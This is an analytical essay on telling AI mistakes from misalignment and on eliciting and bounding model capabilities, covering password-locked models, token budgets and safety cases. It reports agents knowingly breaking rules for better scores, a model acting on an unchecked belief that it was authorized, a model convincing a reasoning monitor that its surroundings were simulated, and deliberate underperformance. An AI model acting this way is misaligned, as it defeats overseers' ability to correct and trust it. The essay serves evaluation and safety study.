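The model already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of that made little difference. Evidence about permission did matter, which suggests that the model mistakenly believed it was authorized. But it had almost never checked. When the investigators asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model could apparently have corrected its mistake by asking itself the same question, so Anthropic still counts its behavior as reckless.

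A system can also act on a false belief while knowing that what it is doing is wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face acted on a false belief about how they would be scored, but realized that their activity was out of bounds and unethical. The false belief helps explain why they thought the activity would be useful, but the activity wasn't a mistake, because they knew they weren't supposed to do it.

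Investigators who find a false belief also need to know whether the system's actions would have been acceptable if the belief had been true. Opus 4.7's actions would have been acceptable if it had really had permission. An agent that knowingly breaks rules to get a better score would still be breaking them if it were right about the scoring. Correcting its belief might remove its reason for that violation, but not its willingness to commit another when it sees an advantage.

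### Choosing a remedy

A single incident may need more than one of these remedies.

| Diagnosis | Evidence that supports it | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction | Clarifying the instruction stops the behavior, even with the same incentives | Clearer instructions, and approval for destructive actions |
| False belief about the situation | Correcting the belief stops the behavior | Accurate information, and isolation from real systems in case the belief is wrong again |
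| Erratic performance | Runs differ without any link to what the system could gain | Shorter tasks, frequent reminders, and combining several attempts |
| Learned shortcut, such as apparent-success seeking | The behavior increases with effort or with the difficulty of checking | Better grading in training, and independent checks of the work |
| Knowing violation | The system understands the limits and breaks them when this helps it | Restricted access, monitoring it can't evade, and retraining or withdrawal |

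Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, but they note that this may be impractical when an action can't be undone. Training can also improve how a model treats evidence. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to RL reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, though it couldn't identify a single cause of the problem in Mythos 5.

Monitoring also has to suit the diagnosis, because if a false or biased belief contributed to an incident, a monitor that accepts the model's account of the situation can make the same error. Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

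A company usually has to decide how to treat a system before it knows whether the system is mistaken or misaligned. Suppose strict safeguards would cost $1 million and would prevent $20 million in damage if the system is misaligned. The safeguards are then worth their cost if the probability of misalignment is above 5%, even though a 5% probability is far too low to conclude that the system is misaligned. The company can restrict the system's access while it investigates, and relax the restrictions if clarifying an instruction or correcting a belief fixes the problem.

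## What does this mean for tests of what a model can do?

Developers and governments also test models before anything has gone wrong, for example to find out whether a model could break into a computer network. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task under at least some conditions, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task under that test's conditions.

### Four reasons for failing

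Suppose a tester asks a model to extract the records from a file in an obscure old format, and the model fails. It may not know the format. It may know the format but almost always try a more common one first. It may misread the task and write a description of the file instead of extracting the records. Or it may make little effort, perhaps giving up after one try or refusing because the records look private.

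The transcript often contains clues to the cause, and a second test can check them.

| Cause | Sign | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model makes up details of the format and fails even on small pieces of the task | Give it the format's specification |
| Knowledge it rarely uses | A few attempts start correctly, or it can describe the format when asked | Run many more attempts, or show it one worked example |
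| Misread task | It does competent work on the wrong task | Reword the instructions and have it restate the goal before it starts |
| Lack of effort | It stops early, skips checks it can do, or refuses | Require a minimum amount of work, or test a version without training to refuse |

The follow-up tests can mislead too. A specification might help a model that already knew the format by reminding it to use what it knew. Asking the model to describe the format from memory first would help distinguish this case from one where the model didn't know the format.

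Even very capable models misread tasks. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. Models also often put in too little effort, like the one that measured each block once while noting that it should probably measure again. Some models deliberately underperform.

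### What 100 failures can rule out

As with pass@k, a model with success rate p fails all of n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, that gives

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The test therefore makes a success rate above about 3% unlikely, but a model with a 1% rate would still get this result 37% of the time. In 500 attempts, that model would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. After n failures and no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

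Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on if the user can keep trying and see which attempt works. Someone trying to unlock a stolen file on their own computer can make 500 attempts, but an intruder can't if the first failure sets off an alarm.

The bound also applies only to the prompt, tools and time limit in the test. Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time with the tester's prompt and 30% of the time with a better one. The chance that all 100 attempts with the tester's prompt fail is about 90%, and the 3% bound would then be correct for that prompt but ten times too low for the better one. Varying the prompt is usually wiser than repeating it. If the tester wrote ten prompts, including the better one, and made ten attempts with each, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%.

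### Bringing out an ability or supplying it

Testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to bring out a model's capabilities, which is called elicitation. But some of these methods can also supply a capability the model lacked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative range of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, provided the prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

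| Method | When it brings out an existing ability | When it supplies something new |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | It clarifies the task or asks for more care | It contains facts or a procedure the model didn't know |
| Tools | They carry out steps the model could already plan | A search returns missing facts, or a program does work the model can't |
| Repeated attempts | They reveal rare successes | Someone tells the model which attempts were wrong |
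| Worked examples in the prompt | They show what kind of answer is wanted | They demonstrate an unfamiliar method |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | A few solutions make an existing skill the default | Many solutions teach the skill |
| RL | It makes rare successes common | It leads the model to new combinations of its skills |

Whether a tester should leave out anything that supplies new knowledge depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned in training should leave out the dictionary. A company that wants to know what harm its customers could do should include it, because any of them could buy one.

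Fine-tuning is the hardest method to interpret. Suppose a tester trains a model on 10,000 solved problems and its success rate rises from 2% to 60%. The model may have had the skill before this training, or it may have learned it from the 10,000 solutions. Training on only a few solutions makes it less likely that the model learned the skill from them, because a few solutions can show the model what kind of answer to give but can't contain much of a broad skill.

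The tester should also measure the result on held-out tasks that differ in kind from the training problems, so that the model can't succeed just by copying a method from the examples. The tester could also give the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill. None of these precautions is perfect, since a single example can convey a trick that solves a whole class of problems.

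### Models with a password

When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, testers usually can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the method was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion on programming problems. The researchers then tried to restore the better performance without the password, and tested the models on problems they had kept out of training.

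On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorize. These models could already program when given the password, and one demonstration could hardly have taught them how, so the training must mostly have brought out an existing skill.

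The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models given demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Testers could therefore underestimate a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people or models writing the demonstrations.

Training on one subject often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, the models did as well across all areas as models trained on a mixture. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though less reliably on MMLU. Demonstrations from subjects in which the models had not been locked were not very effective. A tester who trains a model only on harmless problems may therefore miss a dangerous skill.

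The researchers also tried RL without demonstrations, rewarding only correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and finding errors in code, but it worked less well in mathematics. The locked model had little coverage there because the 1-billion-parameter model it imitated was very bad at math. Models locked into producing random text did not improve at all, even though the ability was still in the network.

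These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers trained the models to do the tasks well and then added a simple rule for hiding that ability, which further training might easily undo. To test this, they trained tiny networks that had the password rule from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking similar networks that learned the rule later, though the amount was still small. Abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to reach, and the models were far smaller than 2026 models.

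### How much larger budgets reveal

A test can also end before the model has finished. Agents use tokens as they reason, run commands and read the results, and testers usually limit how many they can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers to a problem and counted the best one. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

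The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in HealthBench's own points. The gains in the last two columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
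| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger budgets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains look small because the usual limits were already high. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this research, reports that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the limit increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

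Part of the gain from repeated answers came from new information. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 points when the models learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. Counting the best answer also gives full credit to a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the tests. Whether to count the best answer depends on whether users could recognize it. Someone attacking a computer can see when an attack works, but a patient asking for medical advice often can't tell which of several answers is correct.

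A low token limit cuts off the longest, hardest tasks first. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, at least in software and cybersecurity. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. In the institute's set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

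The token limit can greatly change an estimate of what a model can do. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human. For the best models in its study, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more than older ones from higher limits. A test that keeps the same limit year after year will therefore underestimate both the latest models and the pace of progress.

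In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a single score is enough if increasing the budget barely changes it. If the score is still rising, the measure has to take the budget into account. A flat curve shows only that more of the same effort doesn't help. It doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since the model may have misread its instructions and used 50 million tokens on the wrong task.

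### What published studies leave out

Academic studies face the same problems with less money and longer delays. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

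The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, most papers don't give a testing date, so the audit generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. The work in those papers may have been more careful than most, so the figure for the whole field is uncertain. The gap was above zero under every assumption the researchers tried.

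Papers also include little information about how much effort went into getting good results. Of those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on. Even among papers whose full text the researchers could check, the figure was 21.2%. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts presented conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

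These figures don't show how often studies under-elicit models. A paper that doesn't mention the reasoning mode may have used it, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any study with a newer model or better settings. In their illustration, a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark falls to 9.9% after nine changes, such as removing tools. But they estimated six of the nine effects, and the other three comparisons also switched to an older model, so the size of the drop is a rough guess. Papers with negative conclusions also didn't test models significantly further behind than papers with positive ones did. The audit gives readers good reason to check which model and settings a paper used before accepting that "AI can't" do something, but not to assume that it can.

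### When a safety case depends on inability

Companies sometimes cite a model's failure on capability tests to argue that it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three arguments that safety cases typically use. An inability argument holds that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those capabilities. An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

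A model may gain an ability without any retraining. This weakens the attractive argument that a model's goals don't matter if it can't act on them. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and a model completes each of the first two 90% of the time but the third only 0.1% of the time, because it doesn't know how a certain machine works. It then succeeds at the whole task about once in 1,200 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts would probably record no successes. If someone publishes the machine's manual and the model can then do the third step 90% of the time, its success rate on the whole task rises to 73% with no change to its weights or goals.

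A tester could have anticipated this by giving the model the correct answer to the third step and measuring how often it completed the rest. It would have succeeded 81% of the time, showing that the safety case depended on one missing piece of information. The harder that information was to find, the longer the safety case would hold.

New tools and better prompts can have the same effect as the manual. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. UK AISI lists changes that could call for new tests after release, including web search, a longer context window, a fine-tuning service for customers, and new agent software from other companies. A claim that a model can't do something should therefore state the tools, documents, token budget and elicitation methods it covers.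 If any of these changes substantially, the claim needs new evidence.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model can't do something. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim. By June, METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend.

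Models' limited ability has nevertheless remained central to judgments about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

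Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave a more detailed assessment based on extensive private data. METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. So the main reason for thinking the risk was low could already have been weakening, even while the risk itself was still low.

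If an inability argument fails, a company has to rely on control or alignment. Alignment is hard to establish quickly, partly because a model that couldn't carry out a harmful plan has had little opportunity to show whether it would. The company therefore needs working safeguards before the model gains the missing ability, which may happen as soon as someone else publishes a manual.
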